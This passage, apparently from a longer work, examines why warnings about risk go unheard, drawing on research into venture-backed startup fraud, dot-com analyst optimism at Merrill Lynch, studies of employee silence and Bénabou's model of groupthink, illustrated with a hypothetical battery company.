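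The preferred stock part of the model is weaker than the example suggests. Participating preferred has become less common since 2008, and holders of ordinary convertible preferred must choose between their money back and their share of the sale. In the battery example, a fund with convertible stock would choose half of $100 million over its $40 million, so the founder would receive $50 million and the preference would not affect her choice. Broughman and Wansley concede that convertible stock can even discourage risk when the likely sale prices are close to the point where investors switch. They argue that both kinds still favour huge successes, because most startups never reach a price at which founders are paid much. They think the unwritten rewards matter more than the type of stock.

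Investors have certainly given up control of boards, and they now replace founders less often. A study from the mid-1990s found that about 40 percent of founders who ran their companies lost the job within forty months. Among startups first funded between 2004 and 2014, the figure was about 15 percent within four years. The samples differ, but the drop is large. Some firms make a selling point of keeping founders in place. Founders Fund, the venture firm led by Peter Thiel, has a policy of not replacing them.

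Venture investors now scrutinise startups less closely, partly for reasons other than an appetite for risk. Software startups became cheaper to launch, so some investors put small sums into many companies and give each little attention. Investors also compete for deals. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025), a study of how venture firms check companies before investing, argues that each firm has a reason to invest quickly and rely on other firms' checks, because a slow and suspicious investor loses its founder-friendly reputation. If every firm does this, no firm checks the company.

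Competition alone does not explain why investors would offer founders less monitoring. The economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda have pointed out that if monitoring makes companies more valuable, investors could compete by monitoring and offering a higher price. Broughman and Wansley answer that a higher price leaves the founder with more shares in one risky company, and she values each extra dollar of uncertain wealth at less than a dollar. This is a good answer if founders dislike risk as much as the model assumes. But a founder who simply enjoys being in charge would also choose less monitoring over a higher price, and Broughman and Wansley hope future research will separate the two motives.

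Broughman and Wansley also say that investors almost never sue founders. When the venture firm Benchmark sued Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, other founders and investors said publicly that they would hesitate to work with Benchmark. But *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (Epstein, 2026), a newsletter for directors, reports new work by Abe Cable and Emily Strauss that found lawsuits involving venture firms are far more common than most people assume. Lawsuits involving venture firms include suits against them, so the finding weakens Broughman and Wansley's claim but does not refute it.

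There is little evidence of what investors tell founders in private. Broughman and Wansley infer what they say from investors' public statements and from patterns in how startups behave. They also cite Parker Conrad, the chief executive of Zenefits, who recalled a venture investor on its board saying that a plan to hire twenty salespeople should have been five times bigger.

### Fraud in venture-backed companies

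If venture investors monitored their companies well, those companies should commit less fraud than others. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a database of 550 American startups founded since 2000 that had faced fraud cases. The cases came from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Justice, shareholder class actions and a legal database, and did not include any that courts had dismissed.

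Comparing private companies directly would be unfair, because regulators and journalists know far more about startups with venture money than about other private firms. Dyck and colleagues therefore compared newly listed companies, which all face similar disclosure rules. They counted a company as a likely fraud if shareholders brought a class action over a period that began within two years of the listing, assuming that problems which surface so soon began before the listing.

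Companies with venture money were 4.8 percentage points more likely to face such a suit than companies without it that listed in the same year and industry, after adjusting for size and growth. The average for the whole sample was about 8 percent. When Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) enlarged the study to 614 cases, the gap was 4.4 points. Their latest version has 654 cases and reaches the same main findings.

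The 2025 version also reports a clear gap of 4.9 points in 2013–2023 (margin of error about 2 to 8) and a statistically insignificant gap of 3.8 points in 2002–2012 (roughly −2 to 9). A wider gap in the later period would fit the rise of founder-friendly investing, but the earlier sample was less than half the size, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gap grew.

Dyck and colleagues followed American venture-backed companies year by year from their founding to see what predicted the start of a fraud. Founder control was one of the strongest predictors. Companies whose founders controlled the board were 88 percent more likely to start a fraud than those where investors held or shared control, and the pattern also appeared within the same company as its board changed. Fraud was also more likely when investors owned less of the company and when there were more of them, perhaps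 because each left the checking to the others. It was more likely, too, when investors had participating stock or the right to more than their money back, which made the founder's payoff more like an option.

Startups that raised their first round when investors were paying high prices in their industry were more likely to commit fraud later. An increase of one standard deviation in those prices was associated with a 27 percent higher rate of fraud, after allowing for the startup's own valuation. Among venture-backed companies that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85 percent had a detected fraud, so a 27 percent increase would bring the rate to about 2.3 percent.

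Overall, the governance measures had 5.6 times the predictive power of founders' personal characteristics. Education, gender and age did not predict fraud once the researchers had accounted for control and contracts, and having a single founder or an experienced one had only weak effects. The researchers did not measure optimism or how founders react to bad news, so these results do not show that optimism is harmless.

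All these results are correlations, and other factors may explain them. For example, a founder with a fashionable product can demand control of the board, and may also come under more pressure to fake results when growth slows. Comparing the same company at different times removes fixed differences between founders, but not changes that affect both control of the board and the pressure to fake results.

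Facing a fraud case did not seem to hurt founders' later careers as entrepreneurs. Dyck and colleagues matched each founder who had faced one with similar founders who had not, and over the next six years the two groups started about the same number of new venture-backed companies. Lyu and Shen found, however, that venture firms that had backed a scam startup invested less afterwards, screened and monitored more carefully, and raised less money for their own funds.

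### Lying to investors and ignoring an engineer

Fraud is a poor measure of whether anyone heard a risk concern. Investors were among the victims in 88 percent of the SEC cases. Of all the cases, 72 percent involved false statements about finances and 28 percent involved false statements about products. A company that invents customers may still be safe to buy from. The chief executive of the battery company could also read the test results and launch anyway without committing fraud, as long as she told nobody that the switch worked.

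Fraud and safety problems sometimes overlap. Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, settled for $15 million after shareholders alleged that it knew from its own tests, before it went public, that its heart-rate readings were inaccurate. Theranos is another example. Research on fraud may also help explain when employees object. *A fish rots from the head down* (2026), a University of St.Gallen study, attributes the persistence of startup fraud to three conditions that an engineer with a safety warning would also face: the founder's concentrated influence, weak safeguards, and employees' loyalty to the company and its mission.

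Fraud differs from the battery example mainly in who gets hurt. Investors lose money when a founder lies to them, so they have a strong reason to use a board majority to stop it. In the battery example, they gain from a gamble that harms other people. The lower fraud rate at companies with investor-controlled boards is therefore good evidence that monitoring works when investors are the likely victims, but it does not show that the same directors would delay a launch to protect customers. Founder control removes people who could overrule a reckless founder, but under the risk-seeking model those people could also overrule a careful one.

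Undetected fraud complicates the results further, because researchers observe the true rate of fraud multiplied by the chance of detection. Between 2002 and 2022, about 10 percent of newly listed companies with venture money faced a class action of the relevant kind, compared with 5 percent of the others. The same rates would appear if one company in five committed fraud in both groups, but shareholders' lawyers caught half of the fraudulent venture-backed companies and a quarter of the other fraudulent ones.

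Studying newly listed companies and comparing firms of similar size and growth in the same industry both make such a large difference in detection less likely. But lawyers tend to sue after a sharp fall in the share price, and the adjustments do not account for share-price volatility. If venture-backed companies have bigger falls, they will attract more suits for the same amount of fraud. When Dyck and colleagues counted only cases that settled for at least $3 million, which should exclude many weak suits, the gap shrank to about 2 points, partly because there were fewer such cases.

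The finding on founder control could understate or overstate the true difference. A founder who controls the board can hide a fraud for longer, which would make the true difference larger than 88 percent. But investors with a board majority can remove a dishonest founder without a lawsuit. Broughman and Wansley think investors usually prefer to keep misconduct private, to protect their reputation with other founders. If so, some companies that look honest in the data had a fraud that the board dealt with privately, and the 88 percent difference partly reflects investors avoiding court as well as preventing fraud.

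## Hype and the dot-com years

Dyck and colleagues linked high startup prices to later fraud. One reason for those prices is hype, collective excitement that raises expectations of a technology or company above what it has shown so far. Hype can turn out to be right, because the evidence may come later. In 1995, the promise that hundreds of millions of people would shop online was hype because nobody had shown it, but it later came true.

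Overoptimism is an individual's error, and people can spread hype without being overoptimistic. The founder of the battery company could help to hype electric bicycles despite her private estimate of 10 percent. In a bubble, prices rise far above what the assets are worth and then usually collapse. Investors can inflate a bubble without believing the hype, by buying shares they consider overpriced in the hope of selling them for more. Hype can also fade without a price collapse, or last until the technology starts to deliver what was promised.

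The engineer with the faulty switch could show her test results to an overoptimistic founder and perhaps change the founder's mind, but she can't do that with the journalists, customers and investors who are excited about electric bicycles. Even if the founder believed her, they would still expect the launch.

Some people defend hype because a new technology needs money before anyone can prove that it works. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people often start difficult projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and that once committed, they put all their energy into solving them. But people who have committed their money and reputation could put the same energy into hiding the difficulties.

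### The hype cycle

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, popularised the idea that hype follows a regular course. In 1995 its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the "hype cycle", a curve of expectations over time. A breakthrough or product launch raises expectations to a peak, and they then drop into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover more slowly and level off as people learn what the technology is good for.

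Garud, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Hype in entrepreneurial settings*, use a looser version for new ventures. Entrepreneurs begin by describing an unvalidated product in exciting language. If others take up the vision, expectations rise quickly. If the venture then falls short, momentum reverses and the product may carry a stigma, though entrepreneurs sometimes revive it. Garud and colleagues add that not every case goes through all these stages.

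Researchers have stronger doubts about Gartner's curve. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, thinks it describes events wrongly and calls it a folk theory, popular because its story is plausible. Other critics object that technologies change as people use them, so the product that eventually succeeds may differ from the one that caused the excitement. Outside events also matter, such as the 2010 Nobel Prize for work on graphene, a very thin and strong form of carbon, which brought the material new attention and funding that no curve could have predicted.

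The curve is also hard to disprove because it sets no time limit on the trough, so a technology that has failed looks the same as one that is about to recover. A founder can therefore tell worried staff that every great technology goes through a period of doubt. If she says this in reply to the engineer's test results, she is dismissing a risk concern.

### Who got the better jobs

In the late 1990s investors bid up the shares of internet companies, many of which had never made a profit. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Throughout the boom, analysts at brokerages published earnings forecasts and advice on which shares to buy. The brokerages earned commissions when clients traded, and the larger ones also earned fees for underwriting, or selling a company's new shares to investors. Both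 businesses did better when investors were enthusiastic.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tested whether brokerage houses rewarded analysts for enthusiasm. Their data covered about 12,000 analysts at about 600 houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no figures on pay, so they tracked moves between houses, because moving to a high-status house usually meant more money and prestige. Each year they counted the ten houses with the most star analysts, according to a poll of money managers, as high-status and the rest as low-status.

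Hong and Kubik measured accuracy by ranking all the analysts who covered a company on how far their earnings forecasts missed the actual figure. The best scored 100, the worst scored 0 and the others fell in between, so an analyst who came fifth out of eight scored about 43. The two researchers measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was higher than the average of the others' forecasts. They averaged each score across all the analyst's companies over three years. A typical analyst was above the others' average for 48 percent of companies, and the most optimistic tenth were above it for about 65 percent or more.

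They then estimated how each score affected the chance of a move in the following year, adjusting for the analyst's experience, current house, number of companies covered, and the year. The estimates for optimism also adjust for accuracy, so the comparison is between equally accurate analysts.

| | Chance of leaving a top-ten house for a lesser one | Chance of moving up to a top-ten house |
|---|---|---|
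| Average per year | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Least accurate tenth | 62% higher | 52% lower |
| Most accurate tenth | 32% lower (not significant) | 41% higher |
| Most optimistic tenth | 38% lower | 90% higher |
| Least optimistic tenth | 10% higher (not significant) | 6% lower (not significant) |

Accuracy clearly helped, which contradicts the cynical view that nobody cared about it. But extreme optimism seems to have helped analysts move up about twice as much as extreme accuracy did. The 90 percent figure is imprecise and only just statistically significant. The figure for moves down is more reliable.

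Brokerage houses do not seem to have punished pessimists much. They could still have filled up with optimists without any manager silencing anyone, because small differences in promotion rates add up. Suppose 100 very optimistic analysts and 100 others start at low-status houses, and each year 5.2 percent of the first group and 2.7 percent of the second move up to high-status ones. After five years, about 23 of the optimists and 13 of the others have moved up, so optimists make up nearly two-thirds of the newcomers at the high-status houses.

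Other explanations are possible. Optimistic analysts might apply for more jobs or do better in interviews. Hong and Kubik also point out that an optimistic report needs convincing evidence behind it, so analysts may have been rewarded partly for skill at persuasion. They suggest that conscience keeps more analysts from simply raising their forecasts.

The boom seems to have strengthened the pattern. Before 1996, being among the least accurate raised an analyst's chance of leaving a top house by 8.1 percentage points, but from 1996 to 2000 it raised it by only 4.6. Being among the most optimistic lowered that chance by about 2 points in the earlier period and about 4 in the later one. The evidence that optimism mattered more is weaker than the evidence that accuracy mattered less, because a difference as large as the one for optimism would appear by chance about one time in seven even if its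 effect had not changed.

### Whether analysts believed what they wrote

Hong and Kubik's results would look the same whether the successful optimists were sincere or pretending. A brokerage house might prefer sincere optimists because they would be more convincing. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) distinguished the two using analysts' published buy or sell recommendations and earnings forecasts.

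An analyst who sincerely expects a company to do well should be positive in both recommendations and earnings forecasts, while one who wants to please the company has reason to treat them differently. Managers like a "buy" recommendation, but shortly before announcing results they prefer a low forecast, because beating it looks good. Investors also read the two differently. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found from trading records that large investors allowed for the upward tilt in recommendations, while small investors took them at face value. An inflated recommendation therefore attracted small investors with little harm to the analyst's reputation among large ones, who would notice an inflated forecast.

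They compared recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day, using data from 1994 to 2008. They called an analyst affiliated if the analyst's bank had recently underwritten the company's shares. To make the comparison fair, they included only companies that had recently issued shares and analysts who were affiliated with some companies but not others. Among unaffiliated analysts, more positive recommendations tended to go with slightly higher forecasts, though the link was not significant. Among affiliated analysts, more positive recommendations went with lower forecasts. The main estimate of the difference between the two groups is about 1.8 times its standard error, which is significant at the 5 percent level only if one assumes the direction of the difference in advance, as their theory does.

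A sincere analyst could also recommend a company while expecting poor earnings that year, and many people held that view of internet startups. Sincerity does not as easily explain why this combination would be more common when the analyst's own bank had sold the company's shares.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found that analysts who had paired a high recommendation with a lower forecast did so again for the same company 62 percent of the time, while analysts who had not done so before did it 49 percent of the time. The pattern was just as persistent among unaffiliated analysts. They conclude that more than half of all analysts deliberately distorted their advice. That figure deserves less weight than the repeat rates, because comparing two noisy numbers will make some honest analysts look dishonest. Even so, the results are reasonable evidence that some of the optimism was insincere.

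### A junior analyst objects

Merrill Lynch, one of the world's largest brokerages, replaced its internet analyst Jonathan Cohen with Henry Blodget. According to press accounts that Hong and Kubik cite, Cohen used valuation models and could not accept the projections companies gave him, while Blodget was happy to follow them. Direct evidence of what analysts believed came from their e-mails.

Merrill rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), once for the next year and once for the longer term. The SEC's complaint against Blodget alleges that he gave no internet company a 4 or 5 between 1999 and 2001. In September 2000 Merrill won work raising money for a subsidiary of GoTo.com, a company that sold advertising alongside internet searches, and agreed to start covering GoTo's shares. In November Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion of the shares.

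The junior analyst saw no reason to own GoTo's shares, and objected that a 2-2 rating would steer ordinary customers' retirement savings into them to please the company's managers. "We are losing people money and I don't like it," the analyst wrote in the e-mail, and called the analysts' independence from the bankers a big lie.

Merrill's research managers wanted to rate GoTo 3-2. One banker preferred to wait until the shares reached $10 and then publish 3-1, a neutral rating for the coming year and a "buy" for the long term. The price passed $10 the following week, and Blodget published 3-1 on 11 January 2001. When a client asked him that day what was interesting about GoTo except the banking fees, he replied, "Nothin."

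The objection reached someone able to act on it and may have had some effect, since the rating for the coming year was a 3 rather than a 2. But the published report did not disclose the doubts to customers, and the complaint mentions no reply to the junior analyst's main point, that bankers were influencing the rating.

The warning's prediction was wrong for the next few months. GoTo closed at $23.90 on 22 May 2001, so a customer who had bought at $10 would have more than doubled her money. The SEC called the January report fraudulent because it hid what the analysts thought, and that was true however the shares performed afterwards. By May Blodget was telling a client privately that the price had risen too far, while Merrill's reports still recommended the shares. On 25 May GoTo's managers told Merrill that they were leaning towards another bank for their next share sale. Within hours a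 colleague sent Blodget a draft downgrade, which he welcomed with an obscenity about the company. He published it on 6 June, the day GoTo announced that Merrill had not won the work.

Other customers did lose money. InfoSpace, which supplied information services to websites, was on Merrill's list of fifteen favourite shares from March to December 2000. In July Blodget called it a "powder keg" in an e-mail, and in October he called it a piece of junk. Merrill kept its highest rating on the shares until 11 December, when the price was $13.81, down from $140 in January.

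The analysts also had a financial reason to help the bankers. In November 2000 Merrill's research managers asked every analyst to list their contributions to investment banking that year. Blodget listed more than 52 completed or possible deals and estimated that deals involving his team had brought in about $115 million.

Blodget settled these allegations before any trial, and regulators had an incentive to pick the most damaging e-mails from three years of correspondence. The complaint also contains some evidence in the analysts' favour. Blodget's team vetoed deals when it could not support a favourable rating, and the reports labelled these companies high risk. One colleague wrote that he still believed in InfoSpace for the long term. Some of the optimism at Merrill was probably sincere, even while Blodget was mocking the companies in private.

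### The settlement and the rules since

Congress and the SEC began examining analysts' conflicts of interest in 2001. In April 2002, New York's attorney general announced a case against Merrill based on its internal e-mails, according to a press release from the Alabama Securities Commission (2003). State and federal regulators then jointly investigated the other leading investment banks and reached an outline agreement in December.

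The final settlement came on 28 April 2003. Ten firms agreed to pay $487.5 million in penalties, give up $387.5 million in gains, and provide $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education, a total of about $1.4 billion, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most, $400 million, and Merrill paid $200 million. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the industry, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003).

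The settlement also limited bankers' power over analysts. Bankers could no longer evaluate analysts, influence their pay or choose which companies they covered. Analysts could no longer help win banking business, and firms had to publish their analysts' past ratings. Congress had already addressed the same problem in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity* explains that the act would leave the supervision and pay of analysts to people outside investment banking.

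These changes addressed only part of the problem. Few low-status houses did much underwriting, yet Hong and Kubik found that optimists at those houses were more likely to move up. They concluded that houses rewarded analysts for promoting shares in general, which earns commissions even without a banking deal with the company.

The settlement's restrictions have now ended. A court loosened some of them in 2010, and in 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, adopted its own rule on analysts' conflicts. On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the remaining restrictions, as it announced in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a federal court approved. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal*, particularly to ending the requirement that a chaperone attend every communication between analysts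 and bankers.

FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, answered him in *Time to Move On*, arguing that the newer rules cover more than 250 other firms, still keep bankers away from analysts' pay and apply to conflicts beyond banking. He also describes a proposed share listing in 2014, when analysts at firms inside and outside the settlement broke the rules to win the business. Cook takes this as evidence that the settlement had become unnecessary, since FINRA punished both groups under its own rules. But FINRA's rules had not prevented the misconduct either, and the case shows that analysts still faced the same temptation after the dot-com years.

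Some lawyers would go further. Lofchie argues in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* that the remaining rules discourage firms from producing research, and that regulators should loosen or drop the limits on how firms pay analysts. Cook agrees that smaller companies now get less coverage. A shortage of research is a real problem, but pay was one of the main ways bankers influenced analysts at Merrill.

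### Warnings about money and warnings about safety

An obvious objection to using this evidence is that the analysts were judging share prices, which put nobody in physical danger. Investors choose their risks and can spread them, unlike the battery company's customers.

Analysts also learn whether they were right far sooner than most engineers do. Companies report earnings every quarter, and Hong and Kubik could score thousands of analysts against the results. If a battery fails once in ten thousand rides, the engineer who warned about it may look wrong for years. Her position is probably worse than an analyst's, because accuracy gave cautious analysts some protection only when employers could observe it, and hers is much harder to observe.

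Other differences might help the engineer. Merrill's customers bore most of the losses from its advice, at least until regulators stepped in, whereas a company whose product injures people can expect lawsuits and a recall. She can also test the switch again herself, while an analyst has to rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

The effect of promotion probably carries over from analysts to startups. If a startup gives its senior jobs to people who forecast success, an engineer's warning will be judged mostly by optimists. This could happen even if the company never punished anyone for speaking up, so a low rate of retaliation would not prove that it hears concerns well. Engineers' careers may work differently from analysts', and testing the idea would require records of which employees gave warnings and who was promoted afterwards.

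Merrill was also a large, old company with no founder in charge and no venture investors. The dot-com evidence therefore supports the idea that organisations reward optimism when they profit from it, but it gives no reason to think startups are worse than banks.

### How much hype investors accept from AI startups

A newer study, *Hype* (Rady, Townsend and colleagues, 2025), looks more directly at startups. It covers 302 artificial intelligence startups that raised 880 rounds of venture funding between 2011 and 2023. The researchers collected the nearly 20,000 press releases that the companies had published in the year before each round. They used software to count words such as "revolutionary" and "unprecedented" and to measure hyperbole, then compared the amount of hype with the valuation investors gave each company.

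Valuations rose with hype up to a point, then fell as hype increased further. Four conditions changed this pattern: the company consistently presented itself as an AI company, the media were covering AI heavily, the company's revenue was growing, and other AI companies were finding buyers. When all four held, valuations kept rising with hype, even at extreme levels.

A company's growing revenue made investors more willing to accept its bold claims, but so did heavy media coverage and other companies' sales, which are much weaker evidence about the company. In a hot market, investors may therefore give a company credit for other companies' success. That gives a founder with private doubts another reason to hide them, in addition to the advantage Hu and Ma found for warm pitches.

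The study is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because companies with better products may write bolder press releases, and investors may have been paying for the products. Every startup in the sample had also raised money, so the results cannot show how many companies exaggerated and raised none. Valuations reflect what investors believed at the time, which in 2000 was a poor guide to what internet companies were worth.

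Rady and colleagues also advise founders never to promise anything they cannot deliver before the money runs out, because investors remember broken promises. The timing of a warning therefore matters. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw before the press release goes out can save the founder from making a promise the company cannot keep. If she finds it afterwards, the founder may already have raised money on that promise, and taking the warning seriously could mean admitting to investors that the claim was false.

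## Why employees stay silent

An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw after her company has raised money on the product may keep it to herself because the news is awkward to deliver. If the founder asks at a launch meeting whether anyone objects, the engineer's silence will look the same as that of a colleague who has read the test results and thinks the product is safe enough, or one who has never seen them. The founder therefore learns very little from hearing no objections.

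A loyal engineer may warn the founder to help the company survive, or say nothing because a delay would hurt her colleagues. The University of St.Gallen study named loyalty as one reason startup fraud persists.

People can also talk themselves out of a worry. If an engineer decides that some failed tests were noise because the alternative is too unpleasant to think about, she no longer has a concern to hold back. She would sincerely tell an interviewer that she had never kept quiet about anything, so interviews and surveys only detect silence in people who know they are withholding something.

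### Forty interviews

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that powerful forces in many organisations make employees withhold information about problems. In their theory, employees learn from one another to believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance, new media and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with a boss.

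Asked why they stayed silent, 12 people said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 11 feared damaging a relationship. Ten thought speaking up would make no difference, and 9 feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. People could give several reasons. The order of the reasons means little because each differs from the next by only one answer. The sample is small, so the true share who think speaking up is futile could be from about 14 to 40 percent.

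The interviewees were part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up, so they may have had more to say than most people. Few of their examples involved danger to anyone. The most common topic was a colleague's or boss's poor performance, and someone who keeps quiet about that might still report a battery that catches fire.

The interviews are more useful for explaining how fear works. Once a manager has called an employee a troublemaker, colleagues may take her questions as attempts to cause trouble and leave her out of discussions. She then struggles to get information and help, her work suffers, and the label looks accurate. This sequence is a theory from Milliken and colleagues, but it explains how raising a concern can end someone's career even if no one decides to punish her. In a startup where people expect one another to believe in the product, "she never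 believed in it" would be a damaging label.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to raise it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," said a woman at an internet consulting firm. Many of her colleagues resigned instead.

### Unspoken rules

In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied people's beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large high-tech company, more than 230 according to Edmondson's HR Magazine article *The importance of psychological safety* and 190 according to Larsen's *In the Presence of Power*. Employees were holding back suggestions for improvement as well as bad news, even though suggestions would seem to carry little risk.

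Larsen lists five beliefs that kept recurring:

- The boss designed the current way of working, so a suggestion will sound like personal criticism.
- Nobody should speak without solid data and a complete solution.
- Speaking up in front of the boss's own superiors is insubordinate.
- Speaking up in front of outsiders embarrasses the boss.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

Detert and Edmondson turned these beliefs into survey questions and found that the answers helped predict silence even after controlling for other known influences.

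The rule about solid data would be especially harmful at the battery company. With the launch six weeks away, an engineer who has seen two failures in twenty trials might wait to speak up until she had run two hundred. Park and Tangirala (2025), in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, report that people are less likely to speak up about ambiguous threats, partly because such threats are hard to think through and partly because people leave them to their leaders. The founder's confidence could therefore silence employees who are not afraid of her.

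Unwritten rules about speaking up can keep employees silent even when they feel no fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that people sometimes do not experience their reluctance as "intense, discrete fear". Speaking up just seems inappropriate to them. Promising not to punish people would do little to encourage an employee who has never noticed that they are choosing to stay silent.

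### Fear or futility

Futility was a more common reason for silence than fear in both the 1981 survey of American federal employees and a later survey of 439 employees by Detert, Burris and Harrison. Some Selected Stories' *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* reports that, in the later survey, about a quarter withheld information because they thought sharing it would waste their time, and about a fifth because they were afraid. In all, 42 percent of respondents admitted to withholding information despite appearing communicative, so employees who talk freely may still be withholding information.

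In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) pooled earlier studies and found that how often people speak up is only weakly related to how often they hold back. The correlation was −0.15, so one measure accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in the other. Someone who speaks about a particular problem is by definition not silent about it, but over a year an engineer can raise ten concerns and keep quiet about an eleventh.

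Silence and speaking up also have different causes. Sherf and colleagues used 162 papers to compare two beliefs, that speaking up is safe and that it will have an effect, according to Psych Safety's page *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*. Safety accounted for 85 percent of the variation in silence that these beliefs predicted, and expected effect for 11 percent. For speaking up, expected effect accounted for 67 percent and safety for 28 percent. A second study, which followed employees for six months, gave similar results. In that study, neither speaking up nor silence predicted people's later beliefs about safety and effect.

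So fear may better explain why people hold back, while futility may better explain why they contribute less. This evidence is stronger than the earlier surveys because it covers far more people and does not rely on employees to explain their own motives. However, it does not measure danger to customers, and people who have given up on being heard may also describe their workplace as unsafe.

Managers need separate remedies for fear and futility. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* recommends that managers explain what happened to an idea, including why they rejected it, and protect people who raise bad ideas or sensitive subjects. A company that only explained its decisions might get plenty of suggestions from the engineer and never learn about the switch. Fear can also be justified, as the firings at OceanGate suggest. Some AI companies have used contracts to restrict what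 their staff can say.

There is little research on silence in startups. Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck (2026), in *Speaking up, falling silent*, followed one new technology company for six years and studied how voice and silence contributed to a toxic culture. They stress how gender and job roles combined there, whereas Detert, Burris and Harrison found no difference between men and women in how much they withheld. Both could be right, since one company can differ from a survey average. But a study of one startup, with no older company for comparison, cannot show whether being a startup made the difference.

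### A bad report reaches everyone

Some employees stay silent because they have talked themselves out of a worry. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) offers an economic model of how this happens. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term in 1972 to describe how close-knit groups suppress doubt. In Bénabou's model, everyone receives the same signal about a shared project. If the signal is bad, each person either faces it or denies it by ignoring it, forgetting it or explaining it away. They then decide whether to keep working on the project, and wait for the result. Because people enjoy hope and suffer dread while they wait, denial makes the wait more pleasant, but it can lead to a bad decision.

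Suppose five people own the battery company equally. They thought the battery was 80 percent likely to be safe, but then they all read a test report showing that it is dangerous. Anyone who accepts the report stops working on the launch, while anyone who denies it carries on and spends 1 unit of effort. If the battery were safe, each person who carried on would add 2 to what everyone eventually gets. Because it is dangerous, each subtracts 2 instead.

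A person's feelings while waiting for the result are worth a quarter of the result she expects. Someone in denial believes the battery is safe, so she expects five people to add 2 each, for a total of 10, and her hope is worth 2.5.

In a second version, the report shows only that the battery is dull and will sell poorly. Each person who carries on then adds 0.5 to everyone's total, which is less than her effort takes from her own. The table gives one employee's total, counting effort, result and feelings.

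| | Dangerous: she faces it | Dangerous: she denies it | Dull: she faces it | Dull: she denies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her four colleagues face it | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Her four colleagues deny it | −10 | −8.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

If her colleagues face the danger, she does better by facing it too. If they deny it, she loses 8 from their work whatever she does. Facing the report then adds a loss of 2 from dread, for a total of −10. If she denies it, she loses 1 to effort and her own work raises the damage from 8 to 10, but she gains 2.5 in hope. Her total is then −8.5, so she does better by denying it too.

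Denial therefore spreads when other people's denial harms you, because the harm makes the truth harder to face. With the dull battery, denial limits itself. Her colleagues' work helps her, which makes the truth easier to accept and reduces the advantage of denial from 2 to 1.5. She still chooses denial here, but someone who was nearly indifferent would switch to facing the facts. Bénabou calls this pattern the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

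The example so far assumes that denial works completely. In Bénabou's main version, people know that they tend to bury bad news, so they only partly trust their memories of good news. If everyone at the company always denies, remembering a good report is no evidence, and the employee goes back to thinking the battery is 80 percent likely to be safe. She then expects 6 instead of 10, which gives her 1.5 in hope. Denial is still the better choice, at −9.5 compared with −10.

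The same five people could therefore settle into a realistic culture or one of denial. Both are possible only if the chance of bad news, multiplied by the gap between the good and bad results, is smaller than the damage colleagues do by carrying on. Here a 20 percent chance times a gap of 20 gives 4, which is less than the damage of 8. If bad news were as likely as good, the product would be 10 and the condition would fail. Bénabou concludes that shared denial is most likely in ventures that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster.

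### Why the founder's view spreads

Some people in a company affect their colleagues more than others do. Suppose a founder replaces the four colleagues, and her decision to press on leaves the employee 8 worse off if the battery is dangerous. The employee's choices are the same as before, so the employee faces the report if the founder faces it and denies it if the founder denies it. But the employee's work on the launch may do the founder very little harm, so the founder's choice depends mainly on how much she dislikes dread.

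Bénabou describes how beliefs "trickle down" a hierarchy without anyone having to give orders or flatter the boss. Realism spreads this way too, so a founder who takes a bad report seriously makes it easier for her staff to do the same.

### Morale, groupthink and the unwelcome dissenter

If all five deny that the battery is dull, each spends 1 on effort and receives 2.5. If they all faced the facts, nobody would work or receive anything, because each would bear the whole cost of her effort and get only a fifth of the benefit. Bénabou calls the shared denial in this case group morale, and it is valuable because it makes people work for one another. With the dangerous battery, shared denial costs each of them 11 in effort and losses, and Bénabou reserves "groupthink" for that case.

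In his model, groupthink makes the wait less pleasant on average than realism does. People who always deny bad news can never fully trust good news, so they get 1.5 in hope whether the battery is safe or not. Realists get 2.5 when it is safe, which is 80 percent of the time, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. Counting effort and results too, realists average 9.2 and deniers 6.5.

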